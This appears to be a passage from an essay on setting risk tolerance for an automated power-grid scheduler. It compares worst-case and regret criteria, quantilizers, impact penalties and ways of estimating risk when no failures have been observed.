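The records don't determine p or the cost. The cost measures how much people mind a blackout compared with higher electricity bills, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on every fact about the grid. The customers who would lose power may also weigh the two differently from the company that saves the money. This is a reason to treat the final choice of a setting as a value judgment about acceptable risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise argues that how safe a critical system needs to be ultimately depends on what people find acceptable.

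Naiff and Goel suggest that people may agree more easily about whether an action has a large impact than about whether it is good. Designers could then cautiously treat an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. This would help them define an impact penalty, but they would still have to decide how much reward justifies a given impact.

Designers can still narrow the choice without agreeing on p. A worst-case criterion selects the policy whose lowest reward across the possible worlds is highest. In the two grid worlds, that policy never uses lean schedules and gets 0.5 in both. A regret criterion measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each world, then selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. That policy uses lean schedules 25% of the time, as a quantilizer does at q = 0.04. Its shortfall is 0.375 in either world, whereas a policy that always uses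 lean schedules has a shortfall of 1.5 in the risky world. Both criteria rule out the boldest settings in the table.

However, caution in the estimates can distort such comparisons. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against comparing an upper bound for one procedure with an observed rate for another. If one procedure has had no failures in 100 trials, its 3/n bound is 3%. A procedure that failed once in 100 trials has an observed rate of 1%, so it looks safer despite its worse record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to put all available knowledge into the prior. That advice works well for a surgeon who knows about similar operations, but it is harder to follow for a catastrophe unlike anything on record. Priors meant to express ignorance don't resolve this, because they give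 different answers. After 3 million trials without a failure, one standard choice gives an expected risk of about one in 3 million, and another gives half that.

The two criteria also give different recommendations, and both depend on which worlds the designers include. Suppose a third world is possible, in which lean schedules are safe but the inspections in ordinary schedules occasionally cause a blackout. If each ordinary schedule had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a loss of 150,000 points, its expected value would be −1, and there would still be a 91% chance that none of the 9,900 ordinary schedules on record had caused a blackout. Including this world raises the recommended share of lean schedules under the worst-case criterion from zero to 43%. The designers therefore still have to judge which worlds are plausible enough to include and how much the losses in each one matter.
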